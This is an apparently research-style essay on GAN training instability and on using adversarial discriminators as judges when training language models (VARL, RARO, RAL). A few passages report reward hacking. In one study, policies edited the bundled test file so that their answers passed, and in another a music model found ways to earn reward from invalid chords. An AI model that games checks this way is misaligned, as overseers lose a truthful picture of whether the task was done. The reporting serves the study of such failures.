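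In Farnia and Ozdaglar's example, the real data follow a bell curve with a standard deviation above 1, but the generator can produce only bell curves with a standard deviation of at most 1. Suppose the real standard deviation is 2 and the generator's is 1, with both curves centred on 0. The optimal discriminator would give a sample at 0 a 33% probability of being real and a sample at 3 a 94% probability, because the generator rarely produces samples that far out. If the discriminator then stayed fixed, the generator would do best to shift all its output into one tail. The discriminator would learn to give samples in that tail a lower probability of being real, and the generator would have to move again. Farnia and Ozdaglar proved that no pair of strategies in this game is stable. Other restrictions on the generator can still allow an equilibrium, so an imperfect generator doesn't always cause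 the problem.

They also looked for equilibria in practice. They trained three standard kinds of GAN on handwritten digits and on faces, for 200,000 generator updates each, then froze the discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000. At an equilibrium, this extra training would not have lowered the generator's loss. In all six cases the loss fell rapidly while the images lost their quality completely.

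This is a problem for training a judge alongside a policy and then keeping it as a grader. Each discriminator had been trained for 200,000 updates to detect the flaws of the same generator that later exploited it, and it was useful only while it kept training.

Training can still be stable without a Nash equilibrium, as long as the discriminator keeps responding to the generator. Farnia and Ozdaglar define a "proximal equilibrium", in which the discriminator can adjust a little after each change in the generator. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) places this equilibrium between a Nash equilibrium, where the discriminator cannot adjust, and a Stackelberg equilibrium, where the generator moves first and the discriminator responds fully.

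### What the remedies repair

The Wasserstein GAN replaces the Jensen–Shannon divergence with the smallest average distance over which one would have to move the generated samples to turn them into the real ones. In the Dirac-GAN this distance is 10 when θ is 10 and 0.1 when θ is 0.1, so progress counts. The discriminator maximises

average score of real samples − average score of generated samples

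under the condition that the difference between the scores of two samples never exceeds the distance between them (a Lipschitz constraint). Its score can no longer jump from one flat level to another, which deals with the vanishing gradient.

Limiting the discriminator's slope, as the Wasserstein GAN does, doesn't stop the circling. In the Dirac-GAN, the best discriminator has the steepest slope allowed, however close θ is to 0, and that slope has to change sign as soon as θ crosses 0. Mescheder and colleagues proved that the Wasserstein GAN generally fails to converge here if the discriminator makes a fixed number of updates for each generator update. WGAN-GP, a popular variant whose penalty pulls the slope towards 1 instead of 0, also fails on this example, although it has worked well on images.

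Spectral normalisation is another way to keep the score from changing too fast. It divides each of the discriminator's weight matrices by an estimate of its largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can stretch any input.

In *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule Converge to a Local Nash Equilibrium*, Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) gave the two networks different learning rates so that the discriminator could keep up. If the generator changes too fast, the discriminator has to adapt again before the generator can use what the discriminator has learned. Their convergence proof assumes that the discriminator has a local optimum for each fixed generator, and that this optimum shifts smoothly as the generator changes. The Dirac-GAN has no such optimum, because whenever θ isn't 0, a steeper slope is always better for the discriminator. Mescheder and colleagues tried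 two learning rates on the Dirac-GAN and found that this didn't help.

Gradient penalties that pull the slope towards 0 have the best theoretical support. Mescheder and colleagues studied one penalty on real samples, R1, and one on generated samples, R2:

R1 = (γ/2) · average over real samples of ‖slope of D‖²

R2 = (γ/2) · average over generated samples of ‖slope of D‖²

They proved that either penalty makes training converge in GANs of any size, if training starts close enough to the equilibrium and the generator can reproduce the data. The proof therefore doesn't cover Farnia and Ozdaglar's games. In experiments on photographs of 1,000 kinds of object and on large portraits, training soon collapsed without a penalty, and R1 kept it stable.

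According to Thanh-Tung and Tran, these penalties also counter forgetting. They encourage the discriminator to rate each real sample higher than the points around it, a rating that stays correct however the generator's output changes.

### Late collapse in BigGAN

*Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) applied these methods to a much larger GAN, called BigGAN. It raised the best Inception Score on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, from 52.5 to 166.5. Its training still collapsed, even with spectral normalisation and two discriminator updates for every generator update.

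Scaling up improved quality but also caused training to collapse. With up to 1,024 images per batch, the early versions remained stable for a million updates. At 2,048 images per batch, the score improved, but training broke down after 732,000 updates. Roughly doubling the number of parameters brought the breakdown forward to about 295,000 updates, and further design improvements brought it forward to about 165,000. Brock and colleagues kept the version saved just before each collapse.

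Brock and colleagues could prevent the collapse, but doing so greatly lowered the Inception Score. An R1 penalty at the recommended strength of 10 made training stable and cut the score by 45%. The weakest penalty that still worked had a strength of 1 and cut the score by 20%. Dropout and other ways of restraining the discriminator had much the same effect, and restraining only the generator didn't prevent the collapse. They concluded that it was better to accept that training would collapse late and to stop it before then.

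One of Brock and colleagues' checks makes it harder to see the discriminator as a judge of quality. The discriminator correctly classified more than 98% of the photographs it had trained on, but only 50 to 55% of real photographs it had never seen, which is no better than chance. It had memorised the training set, yet the generator learned from its signals to make the best images of its day. Brock and colleagues see no contradiction, since the discriminator's role is to pass on information about the training data, which doesn't require it to generalise. When they trained on 292 million images, the models stayed stable for hundreds of thousands of updates, so the instability may have come partly from too little data.

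### R3GAN

*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) introduced R3GAN, which combines two older ideas and needs none of the usual tricks. It uses both the R1 and R2 gradient penalties, along with a "relativistic" loss, in which the discriminator compares each generated sample with a real one instead of scoring it alone. The generator can't satisfy this loss by moving all its samples just across a single boundary between real and fake, a shortcut that can lead to mode collapse.

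They tested the components separately on a data set with 1,000 kinds of image. With R1 alone, training diverged early under both the ordinary and the relativistic loss, and no penalty strength between 0.1 and 100 prevented this for the relativistic loss. With R1 and R2 together, training was stable under both losses. The generator produced 693 of the 1,000 kinds with the ordinary loss and all of them with the relativistic loss.

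This does not show up in the Dirac-GAN, where R1 and R2 are identical. The convergence proof for R1 applies only near the equilibrium, and a new GAN starts far from it. Early in training, a penalty on real samples does little to constrain the discriminator on generated ones, and in every run that diverged, the discriminator's gradient on generated samples had exploded.

Huang and colleagues compared R3GAN with other models using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), Heusel and colleagues' measure of how far generated images are from real ones, where lower is better. R3GAN scored 2.75 on a standard set of faces, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2, the GAN from which its design started. The new loss directly contributed only a little of this improvement. Its stability mattered mostly because it made it possible to change the architecture. In a shorter test, the loss lowered the FID of a stripped-down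 StyleGAN2 from 12.46 to 11.65, and a modern network architecture then lowered it to 7.05.

Huang and colleagues also compared R3GAN with diffusion models, which build up an image over many passes through a network. On ImageNet pictures of 64 by 64 pixels, R3GAN reached an FID of 2.09 in a single pass, while the diffusion model EDM reached 2.23 in 79 passes. R3GAN's images were slightly less varied than those of many diffusion models. The team had not yet tried it on larger ImageNet pictures or on generating images from text, so its stability at BigGAN's scale is unproven. *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) used it to generate images of embryos, for which data are scarce.

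### A score instead of a slope

Most of these results come from images, where a pixel can be made slightly darker and the slope of the discriminator's score shows how to change every pixel. A language model picks whole tokens, and a word like "Paris" can't be changed slightly, so the model is trained without that slope, using only the judge's score for the finished answer.

The vanishing gradient therefore takes another form. The score can be flat around each answer without doing harm, as long as different answers get different scores. But a discriminator that can reliably tell generated answers from real ones gives all the generated ones nearly 0. Suppose four answers score 0.010, 0.010, 0.010 and 0.014. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so their advantages are −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and 1.73, the same as if the scores had been 0, 0, 0 and 1. The policy still gets a full-sized update,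 but the update is unreliable, as with the log D workaround, because the difference in scores may be noise.

GAN remedies that change the timing of updates or the training data can be applied unchanged to a language model and its judge. A developer can let the judge learn faster than the policy. Heusel and colleagues reported gains from using two learning rates on a text benchmark as well as on images, though they tested a 2017 GAN, not a pre-trained language model. A developer can also keep the policy's old answers as training data for the judge (a replay buffer). Wolf and colleagues found that a reward model does better with answers from all rounds than with only the newest, as one would expect if judges forget as discriminators do.

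R3GAN's relativistic loss passes the difference between two scores through the same function as the Bradley–Terry model, which is already used to train reward models for language models. Using this loss with a language model therefore amounts to training a reward model on pairs in which the reference answer always wins.

The remedies that smooth the discriminator are harder to transfer to language models, because they need a notion of distance between samples. Two images that differ slightly in every pixel look alike and should get similar scores. But "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of France is Lyon" differ by only one word, and a judge needs to score them very differently. Developers could measure how sharply the judge's score changes with the vectors that represent tokens, but they would still have to decide which differences count as small. Spectral normalisation would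 also alter what a judge built from a pre-trained model had already learned, because it rescales the weights.

Damping, however, doesn't depend on distance between texts. In the Dirac-GAN, the gradient penalty is proportional to the square of the discriminator's only weight, ψ. This is ordinary weight decay, which works for any network. The KL penalty on the policy may help in a similar way. If the Dirac-GAN's generator has a penalty of (θ − 1)²/2 for leaving its starting point and the discriminator has no penalty, θ still comes within 0.01 of the target in 100 steps. ψ then settles at 1 instead of 0, because the discriminator's slope must offset the pull of the generator's penalty toward the starting point. If the slope were limited to a value below 1, the generator would stop short of the target.

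A KL limit doesn't by itself remove the equilibrium either. The average of two policies within the limit is also within it, so if the set of possible answers is finite and the discriminator can be any function, the classical minimax theorem guarantees an equilibrium. This guarantee may not hold for a real network with limited capacity, because the average of two policies it can represent may be one it can't.

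BigGAN's discriminator memorised its training images, which is probably the most direct warning for text. The policy can supply the judge with any number of new negative examples, but the references are a fixed set, often with only one per prompt. A judge trained on them repeatedly can memorise them, and it will then give low scores to correct answers that are worded differently, as well as to wrong ones.

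## Does an adversarial judge narrow what the policy writes?

GANs are prone to mode collapse, in which the generator's output shrinks to a few kinds of sample that score well. A mode is a common kind of sample in the data, such as smiling faces in a set of portraits. A language model that collapsed might answer every request for a story with the same plot. The early text GANs lost variety as soon as adversarial training began, and ordinary language models beat them. Since 2025, however, researchers have been adding discriminators to reinforcement learning to restore variety.

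### Collapse with three kinds of story

Suppose a third of the reference stories are ominous, a third funny and a third sad, while 50% of the policy's stories are ominous, 30% funny and 20% sad. The optimal discriminator gives

D(ominous) = 0.333 / (0.333 + 0.5) = 0.40

D(funny) = 0.333 / (0.333 + 0.3) = 0.53

D(sad) = 0.333 / (0.333 + 0.2) = 0.62

These scores correctly favour sad stories, which the policy writes too rarely. But, as in the earlier example of answers A, B and C, a policy that trains for a long time against a frozen discriminator will write only the highest-scoring kind. Retraining the discriminator then lowers the score of sad stories to 0.25 and raises the scores of the other two kinds to 1, so the policy may switch entirely to funny stories. The policy writes all three kinds over the whole run, but only one kind at any moment.

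Whether the policy narrows depends on how far it moves before the discriminator retrains. Suppose an update multiplies each probability by e^D and rescales the results to sum to 1. The shares change from 50, 30 and 20% to 46, 31 and 23%. If the discriminator retrains after each update, the next one gives 43, 32 and 25%, and the shares continue towards a third each. An update a hundred times as strong, which multiplies by e^(100D), would raise sad stories from 20% to 99.99% in one step.

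A language model can also get stuck in a collapsed state, because GRPO learns only from answers that the policy samples. If the policy writes a funny story once in 10,000 attempts and each group has eight answers, about one group in 1,250 contains a funny story. The discriminator would score a funny story close to 1, but that can't affect training until the policy writes one.

### What a small discriminator cannot detect

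The discriminator in this example knows the exact share of each kind of story. A real one has limited capacity, and Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, proved that this can hide a lack of variety. They considered a generator that only repeats a fixed random sample of the real data. If the sample contains about

p / ε²

items, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, then no discriminator with p parameters can gain more than ε by telling the generator's output from the real distribution. With a million parameters and an ε of 0.1, a hundred million items are enough, however many more the real distribution contains.

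The proof relies on there being only a limited number of substantially different discriminators with p parameters, so a large enough sample gives nearly the right average score for all of them at once. Arora and colleagues point out that more training data would not help, because the limit comes from the discriminator's size.

For a language model, the same argument applies to pairs of a prompt and an answer. A policy could have one fixed answer to each prompt, drawn once at random from what experts might have written. Over enough prompts, its pairs would resemble a fresh sample of reference pairs, so a discriminator that scores one pair at a time may not distinguish the two. But a user who sends the same request for a product slogan ten times would get the same slogan each time.

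The theorem shows that a generator with little variety could pass, but not that training produces one. In *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, Arora and Zhang (2017) tested whether it does, using the birthday paradox. Among 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday, although there are 366 possible dates. In general, duplicates become likely once a sample reaches about the square root of the number of possibilities. To estimate variety this way, Arora and Zhang generated batches of images, had a program pick out the 20 most similar pairs in each, and checked by eye whether any were duplicates.

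When DCGAN, a standard GAN design, was trained on about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, a batch of 400 generated faces contained a duplicate at least half the time. This suggests that it could produce fewer than 160,000 distinct faces, less variety than in its training set. A design called ALI needed batches of 1,000, which suggests about a million faces. On a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles, the best GAN of the time produced duplicates in batches of 50 cars or 50 frogs, so it may have had only about 2,500 of each, against 6,000 in the data. The duplicates did not closely resemble any training image, so they were not simply memorised.

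Duplicates would also appear early if one image made up a tenth of the output and the rest were varied, but that would be a fault too. Arora and Zhang could not run the test on models trained without a discriminator, because those models' images were too blurry to compare. They also varied the size of DCGAN's discriminator, in what they call a crude first test. The estimated number of distinct faces grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size before levelling off, roughly as the theory predicts.

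### Text GANs from 2016 to 2019

*SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) dealt with the lack of a usable gradient for text by treating the generator as a reinforcement learning policy, with the discriminator's score for a finished text as its reward. To estimate how much each word contributed, it completed the text in several ways from that word onward and averaged the scores. *Neural Text Generation* (2018), a review by some of the same researchers, describes the generator as typically a recurrent network, the usual kind of language model before the transformer. Several other text GANs appeared soon after SeqGAN.

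Most developers of language GANs measured only the quality of the samples. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) showed that this was misleading, using temperature, a setting that any language model has. A temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results. At T = 0.5, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so the text becomes safer and more repetitive. At a temperature of zero, the model always writes the same text. Anyone can therefore trade variety for quality without further training, so a GAN is worth training only if it produces better text at the same level of variety.

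SeqGAN's main test used a small recurrent network with random weights as the source of the "real" text. It scored samples by their negative log-likelihood under that network, so a lower score means a more probable sample. SeqGAN scored 8.74, and the best of the later GANs in the comparison scored 6.91. A model with ordinary likelihood training, which is trained to predict the next token of existing text, scored 9.40 at the normal temperature. When Caccia and colleagues lowered the temperature, the same model beat every GAN in the comparison. It scored 5.50 at a temperature of 0.4, and 4.58 near zero, where it achieved that score by writing a single sequence over and over.

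Caccia and colleagues then compared models on quality and variety. For news sentences, they measured quality by the overlap of five-word sequences with real news, and repetition by the overlap among the model's own sentences. LeakGAN, one of the stronger GANs, scored 0.27 for quality and 0.51 for repetition. The likelihood model at a temperature of 0.8 did better on both, scoring 0.32 and 0.41. TextGAN had collapsed almost completely, with a repetition score of 0.96. Word overlap is a poor measure of quality, as they acknowledge, but measures based on separate language models ranked the two approaches in the same order.

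Likelihood training did better in this comparison even though Caccia and colleagues put more effort into tuning the GANs. They built their own GAN, combining improvements from several papers, and tried 300 configurations, six times as many as for the likelihood model. The best configurations had long likelihood training beforehand and the smallest learning rate, so adversarial training changed them least. The variety of the samples dropped sharply as soon as adversarial training started. A year later, *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) reported a text GAN that came much closer to likelihood training and was slightly ahead on one measure. Another measure still suggested that the likelihood model's samples were more varied.

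Those GANs wrote single sentences without a prompt, and their developers offered them as a replacement for likelihood training, which penalizes a model for giving low probability to any of its training text. Today's policies get that training before any judge scores them, so the question is whether a discriminator preserves more variety than a fixed reward does.

### How a fixed reward narrows the output

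A fixed reward can greatly reduce variety. If a frozen judge gives ominous stories 7.1 on average and all others 7.0, a policy without a KL penalty maximizes its reward by writing only ominous ones. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, describes reinforcement learning as intrinsically mode-seeking and lists reduced diversity as a significant consequence of reward hacking. Its remedy is to increase the advantage of good images that are unlike the other samples, which doesn't require a discriminator. Text policies collapse in the same way. In the RAL experiments, a policy trained against a frozen judge ended up writing about one topic.

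A discriminator can counteract this because its score for a kind of answer falls as that kind becomes more common. Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, tried a discriminator on a model that plays chords to a musician's melody in real time, without knowing the next notes. Their fixed reward came mainly from networks trained to recognise chords that fit a melody. A policy trained on it learned to repeat a few simple chords that fit almost anything, even though a rule penalised playing the same chord more than four times in a row.

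Wu and colleagues added a discriminator that compares the policy's chord sequences with those in real songs, and gave the policy an extra reward of −log(1 − D). With an optimal discriminator, this equals

log(1 + p_data / p_policy)

where p_data and p_policy are the probabilities of the sequence in the songs and under the policy. The reward is small for a sequence that the policy overuses and grows without limit for one that it neglects. Take two styles of accompaniment, plain and elaborate, that are equally common in the songs, and suppose plain chords earn 0.5 more from the fixed reward. On that reward alone, the policy would play only plain chords. With the extra reward, the totals for the two styles are equal when 72% of the accompaniments are plain. The songs' even split doesn't return, but neither style disappears.

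To keep the discriminator from becoming too strong, Wu and colleagues updated it only 67 times during the policy's 1,000 updates. For the first 200 policy updates, they updated the discriminator once every five. After that, they updated it only when the policy's average extra reward over its last three updates exceeded 1.0. That threshold corresponds to a D of about 0.63, so the discriminator had to rate the policy's chords as more likely real than not before it was updated again.

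Wu and colleagues measured variety with the Vendi Score, an estimate of the number of distinct patterns in a set, and harmony as the share of time during which the melody note belonged to the chord. For melodies that the policy had not trained on:

| Model | Variety | Harmony |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood training only | 29.5 | 0.368 |
| Fixed reward | 20.8 | 0.476 |
| Fixed reward and discriminator | 26.6 | 0.497 |
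| The songs' own chords | 27.9 | 0.727 |

Averaged over three runs, the discriminator raised variety from 20.9 to 25.5, so the single run in the table slightly overstates its effect. These runs used PPO. The effect was larger with a version of GRPO, where variety rose from 16.9 to 26.6. The Vendi Score used an encoder from one of the reward networks, so it is not a fully independent measure of variety.

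Twelve experienced musicians also played with three systems without knowing which was which. They rated the one with the discriminator highest on average for harmony, speed of adaptation and their own sense of control. Its lead over ReaLchords, an earlier system trained with reinforcement learning, was statistically significant for speed and control. One musician complained that ReaLchords kept playing "the same two chords". But ReaLchords had trained on only one of the three song collections and lacked a bonus for varied output, so the discriminator alone may not explain the musicians' preference.

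Wu and colleagues also found limits to the method. When they doubled the weight of the discriminator's reward, harmony fell to 0.456 and variety didn't improve. Co-training the discriminator had stopped one form of reward hacking, but when they removed the rule-based penalties, the policy learned to earn a high reward with invalid chord sequences, even though the discriminator was still training.

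### VARL on stories and tampered tests

VARL, the method from *Right in the Right Way*, applies a similar idea to language models. It multiplies a discriminator's score by a checker's verdict. Only answers that pass the checker receive any reward, so the discriminator trains only on those. The discriminator starts as a copy of the policy's starting model with an added classification output.

For stories, the "checker" was a frozen judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. It compared each of the policy's stories with a human one for the same prompt, and the policy's story passed if Gemini preferred it. The policy was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and the human stories were 25,000 well-rated ones from Reddit. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which took no part in the training, later judged the results. VARL raised the policy's win rate against the human stories from 2% to 22%. Training on Gemini's verdict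 alone did marginally better, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human stories. It also made 30% of the stories overwritten, compared with almost none under the other methods.

GPT-5.5 also classified 200 stories from each model by 15 features, such as genre, pacing and type of ending. The policy trained on Gemini's verdict alone used the narrowest range of features and was the furthest from the human stories, while VARL's stories stayed varied and close to them. Even the strongest KL penalty tested left the stories less human-like than VARL did. *Right in the Right Way* attributes this to the penalty applying to individual tokens, whereas tone and structure belong to the whole text. These measurements pool stories across prompts, however, so they don't show whether the VARL policy would write ten different stories for one prompt.

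The discriminator received short descriptions of plot, characters and style, written by Gemini, instead of the stories themselves. When it received the full text, it relied heavily on length, and the policy's stories swung between longer and shorter during training.

In the reward-hacking experiment, the policy had to combine given numbers to reach a target. It returned its solution together with the file that tested it, so it could pass by editing the test. The references came from OpenAI's o4-mini and deliberately included 10% that cheated this way. Policies that first imitated the references and then trained on the test result alone cheated more than 96% of the time, with or without a KL penalty. With VARL, cheating increased around step 30 but fell to 1% by the end, and the share of puzzles the policy really solved rose from 20% to 60%.

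An ideal discriminator would have allowed more cheating than this, since a tenth of the references cheated. The lower rate may come from a replay buffer, which stored every policy answer that had passed so far and supplied half of the discriminator's examples of policy answers. This kept the burst of cheating around step 30 in the discriminator's training data. The method also trained only the discriminator during a 20-step warm-up, and paused the discriminator's training whenever its accuracy reached 80%. *Right in the Right Way* says these measures reduced the instability of adversarial training but did not eliminate it.

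### Why the newer results differ

The two sets of results compare adversarial training with different baselines, so they conflict less than they seem to. In the music experiment, likelihood training alone still gave the most varied output, 29.5 against 26.6 with the discriminator, which agrees with Caccia and colleagues' finding about variety. A discriminator can reduce variety compared with likelihood training and still preserve much of the variety that would be lost with a fixed reward.

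An adversarial judge can preserve the policy's variety only if the references are varied. If all the Reddit stories had been ominous, VARL's discriminator would have rewarded ominous stories and narrowed what the policy wrote. But the text GANs also had varied references and still collapsed, so some other difference must explain why VARL did not.

The judge's ability is the most plausible explanation. A discriminator that starts as a copy of an 8-billion-parameter language model can already recognise tone and plot, whereas those in the early text GANs had to learn the language from scratch. Arora and Zhang's experiment with discriminator size also supports this explanation, but it used images, and nobody in these studies varied the size of a language model's discriminator while keeping the rest fixed. The music discriminator was a small network, but chord sequences are much simpler than prose,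 and it only had to keep the chords natural because the fixed reward handled harmony.

A capable judge can still memorise its references. When Wu and colleagues gave the discriminator the melody along with the chords, variety fell from 26.6 to 23.5 and harmony from 0.497 to 0.467. They suspect that the discriminator had memorised which chords belonged to which melody. They solved this by withholding the melody, which was possible because the fixed reward already checked whether the chords fit it. A discriminator that has to recognise correct answers by itself needs the prompt.

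In a third experiment, on repairing faulty Python programs, VARL's discriminator didn't learn to recognise correctness. Training with both the discriminator and the test suite raised the share of successful repairs from 50% to 65% and kept the edits about as small as those of human programmers. Training on the tests alone led the policy to rewrite whole programs. When the discriminator supplied the only reward, the edits were small but the policy fixed no more bugs than before.

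## Can a judge that sees only reference answers replace a checker?

VARL uses a discriminator to supplement a checker. *Right in the Right Way* contrasts this with RARO, in which the discriminator replaces the checker. On problems with short exact answers, RARO and a newer method, RAL, have performed nearly as well as training with a checker, or equally well. They have also been tried on poems and scientific abstracts, where it is much harder to tell whether the policy has improved.

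Both methods descend from generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon developed for control problems in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016). The learner has recordings of an expert, but no reward and no way to ask the expert for more. It could copy the expert's action in each situation, but small errors then lead to situations that the recordings don't cover, and the errors compound. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour and trains a policy on it, but this can take a whole reinforcement learning run for each correction to the reward. Ho and Ermon proved that inverse reinforcement learning, in its purest form, produces a policy that takes each action in each situation as often as the expert does. They trained the policy to match those frequencies directly, using a discriminator to measure the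 mismatch. The survey *Imitation Learning* (2021) says that the discriminator and the policy take turns learning, as in a GAN. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives the same end point as for a GAN, a discriminator output of 0.5 in all cases. Ho and Ermon reported that GAIL did much better than competing methods on simulated physical tasks. For a language model, the prompt is the situation and the answer is the action.

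### One model in two roles

RARO trains a single language model both to answer questions and to judge answers. *Escaping the Verifier* derives this game from a limitation of reference answers, which give the expert's answer but not the reasoning behind it. A model that reasons before answering can reach the same answer through countless lines of reasoning, and computing the answer's probability would require adding up the probabilities of all of them, which is impractical.

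The RARO team therefore looked for a reward that leads the policy to the experts' answers. If a policy maximises a reward r(y) minus a KL penalty with price λ, the best policy gives each answer y with a probability proportional to

p_start(y) · e^(r(y)/λ)

where p_start(y) is its probability under the starting model. The best reward is the one that makes the reference answers most probable under this policy. Differentiating their log-probability shows how to improve any given reward: raise it on the reference answers and lower it on the policy's own. When the two kinds of answer have the same distribution, these changes cancel and the reward stops moving. A judge that learns to separate references from policy answers makes the same kind of correction.

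In the simplest version, the judge looks at one answer and decides whether an expert or the policy wrote it. This works badly late in training, because a judge can only guess once the policy resembles the experts, and its guesses become the policy's reward. RARO's judge instead compares the policy's answer with the reference for the same question, without knowing which is which. It reasons about both and then picks one or declares a tie. The rewards are:

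judge: 1 for picking the reference, t_judge for a tie, 0 for picking the policy's answer

policy: 1 if the judge picks its answer, t_policy for a tie, 0 if the judge picks the reference

For maths, a tie gave the judge a reward of 0.55 (t_judge) and the policy 0.6 (t_policy). The judge's expected reward for choosing an answer equals its probability of being right, so it does best to declare a tie whenever it is less than 55% sure. If the policy gives the same correct number as the reference, a judge that had to choose between them would have to guess, and the policy would receive 1 or 0 at random. With a tie, the policy gets 0.6. Ties also mean the game is no longer zero-sum, because the two rewards add up to 1.15 after a tie and 1 after any other verdict.

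The judge's instructions for maths are to decide which of the two answers is correct, with no mention of experts. In one example from the paper, the judge worked out a double integral from scratch, got π, and picked the answer that matched. Its reward still depended only on whether it had picked the reference.

### Puzzles and maths problems

The first test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the policy combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the references, and the RARO team discarded the puzzles that GPT-5 could not solve. The policy, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 2.0% of the test puzzles before training. RARO raised this to 54.4%, compared with 57.7% for training with a checker (RLVR) and 40.7% for fine-tuning on the references alone.

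The fine-tuned model wrote down an expression without searching, so allowing it more tokens didn't help. RARO's policy learned to search, even though the references contained only final answers and so didn't demonstrate how. Given 19, 11, 48 and 6, it tried 19 combinations that failed before finding 48 / (19 − (11 + 6)). With a limit of 256 tokens, it scored 33.1%, worse than the fine-tuned model, but it reached 61.3% with 4,096 tokens, twice its training limit.

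DeepMath, a collection of about 103,000 maths problems with known answers, was harder for the judge. Checking a Countdown solution takes a few sums, whereas checking an answer in DeepMath often means solving the problem again. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved:

| Model size | Before training | Best other method without a checker | RARO | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 29.6 | 37.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
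| 3 billion | 39.4 | 43.1 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
| 7 billion | 44.2 | 49.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |

On Countdown, RARO achieved 94% of the improvement a checker would have brought. On DeepMath, it achieved only 55 to 60%, and the larger models did not close the gap. The plain-language summary of *Escaping the Verifier* says that RARO "came close to checker-based training", which fits Countdown but overstates the DeepMath results. The judge is the same model as the policy, so when the policy can't solve a problem, the judge will often fail to detect a wrong answer.

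The trained judge was also useful after training. In the RARO experiments, the 7-billion-parameter policy wrote 16 answers to each DeepMath problem and the judge picked one in a knockout tournament, which raised accuracy from 57.8% to 68.4%. On Countdown, selection by the judge raised RARO's accuracy to 75.0%, compared with 71.0% for the checker-trained policy under what the paper describes as identical settings. This is consistent with Farnia and Ozdaglar's finding that a frozen discriminator quickly becomes useless as a trainer, because choosing among 16 answers exploits a judge's weaknesses much less than thousands of training updates do.

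RARO needed more training steps than RLVR because the judge had to learn its task before its verdicts were useful. Each step also took 15% longer on Countdown and 32% longer on DeepMath.

### The policy's cycle of tricks

The RARO team removed one component at a time and retrained the smallest model on DeepMath:

| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full RARO | 41.3 |
| Separate models for policy and judge | 39.4 |
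| No ties | 38.6 |
| One answer at a time instead of pairs | 36.9 |
| No reasoning before the verdict | 35.9 |
| No replay buffer | 35.4 |

The paper calls every component essential, but each figure has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, so the differences between full RARO and the two rows directly below it could be due to chance. Without the replay buffer or the judge's reasoning, RARO did no better than fine-tuning on the reference answers, which reached 35.7%.

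Without a replay buffer, the policy cycled through a fixed set of tricks, returning to old ones after the judge had forgotten them. The generated points in Thanh-Tung and Tran's experiment similarly kept travelling round a circle. After about 300 steps, the judge's reward began to swing violently. The judge eventually defaulted to declaring ties, which the rewards encourage when it can no longer tell the answers apart, and the policy stopped learning. In full RARO, the replay buffer supplies half of the judge's comparisons.

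The judge also returned only ties when it had to give its verdict without reasoning first. The policy's reward became much noisier when the judge assessed answers one at a time.

Even in a healthy run, the judge ended up declaring ties about 70% of the time. The policy solved only 41% of the test problems, so the judge probably failed to recognise a wrong answer in many of these ties. In a tie, a wrong answer earns the same 0.6 as a correct one. This may explain part of the gap between RARO and a checker.

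### A separate judge that can be larger

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, a paper from the company Edison Scientific, introduces RAL (reinforced adversarial learning). The judge in RAL is a separate model from the policy, so it can be larger. It reads a prompt and one answer, without the policy's reasoning, and outputs one token, A for a reference answer or B for a generated one. The policy's only reward is the probability that the judge assigns to A. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of 0 and never reaches the judge.

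This reward is graded, whereas RARO's policy can receive only 0, 0.6 or 1. It also removes the need for ties, because a judge that cannot decide gives a probability near one half.

RAL uses an update gate to keep the judge from getting too far ahead of the policy. The training program tracks a moving average of the judge's accuracy on the latest answers. After a warm-up period, the judge skips its update whenever this average is above a threshold, usually 75%, while the policy continues to learn from the judge's scores. As the policy improves, the judge's accuracy drops and its updates resume. Most runs also limited the number of consecutive skips to 50, so that the judge did not become outdated as the policy changed.

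In the last and largest experiment, the RAL team also averaged the judge over time. One copy trained on the classification task, while a second copy supplied the rewards and moved slowly towards the first:

new reward weights = 0.995 · old reward weights + 0.005 · training weights

At this rate, it takes about 138 updates for half of a lasting change in the training copy to reach the copy that scores the policy. The reward therefore drifts instead of jumping, but a newly discovered trick is also rewarded for longer.

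The RAL team first tried three tasks for which a checker exists, and used the checker only to measure the results. In multiplication, the policy had to find the product of two four-digit numbers. In Countdown-Code, it had to write the solution to a Countdown puzzle into a small Python file that came with a test. In the third task, it had to convert a SMILES string, a way of writing a molecule as a line of text, into a chemical formula. Ethanol, for example, is CCO in SMILES and C2H6O as a formula. The table gives the share of correct answers with 95% confidence intervals:

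| Training signal | Multiplication | Countdown-Code | SMILES to formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker | 0.938 ± 0.017 | 0.858 ± 0.024 | 0.679 ± 0.033 |
| RAL, large judge | 0.949 ± 0.016 | 0.878 ± 0.023 | 0.816 ± 0.027 |
| RAL, judge as large as the policy | 0.861 ± 0.024 | 0.718 ± 0.031 | 0.773 ± 0.029 |
| Fine-tuning on references | 0.005 ± 0.008 | 0.449 ± 0.034 | 0.945 ± 0.016 |

The policies had 0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, and the large judges had 4, 32 and 32 billion. On the first two tasks, RAL with a large judge matched the checker. It was slightly ahead, but the intervals overlap, so the results don't show that it was better.

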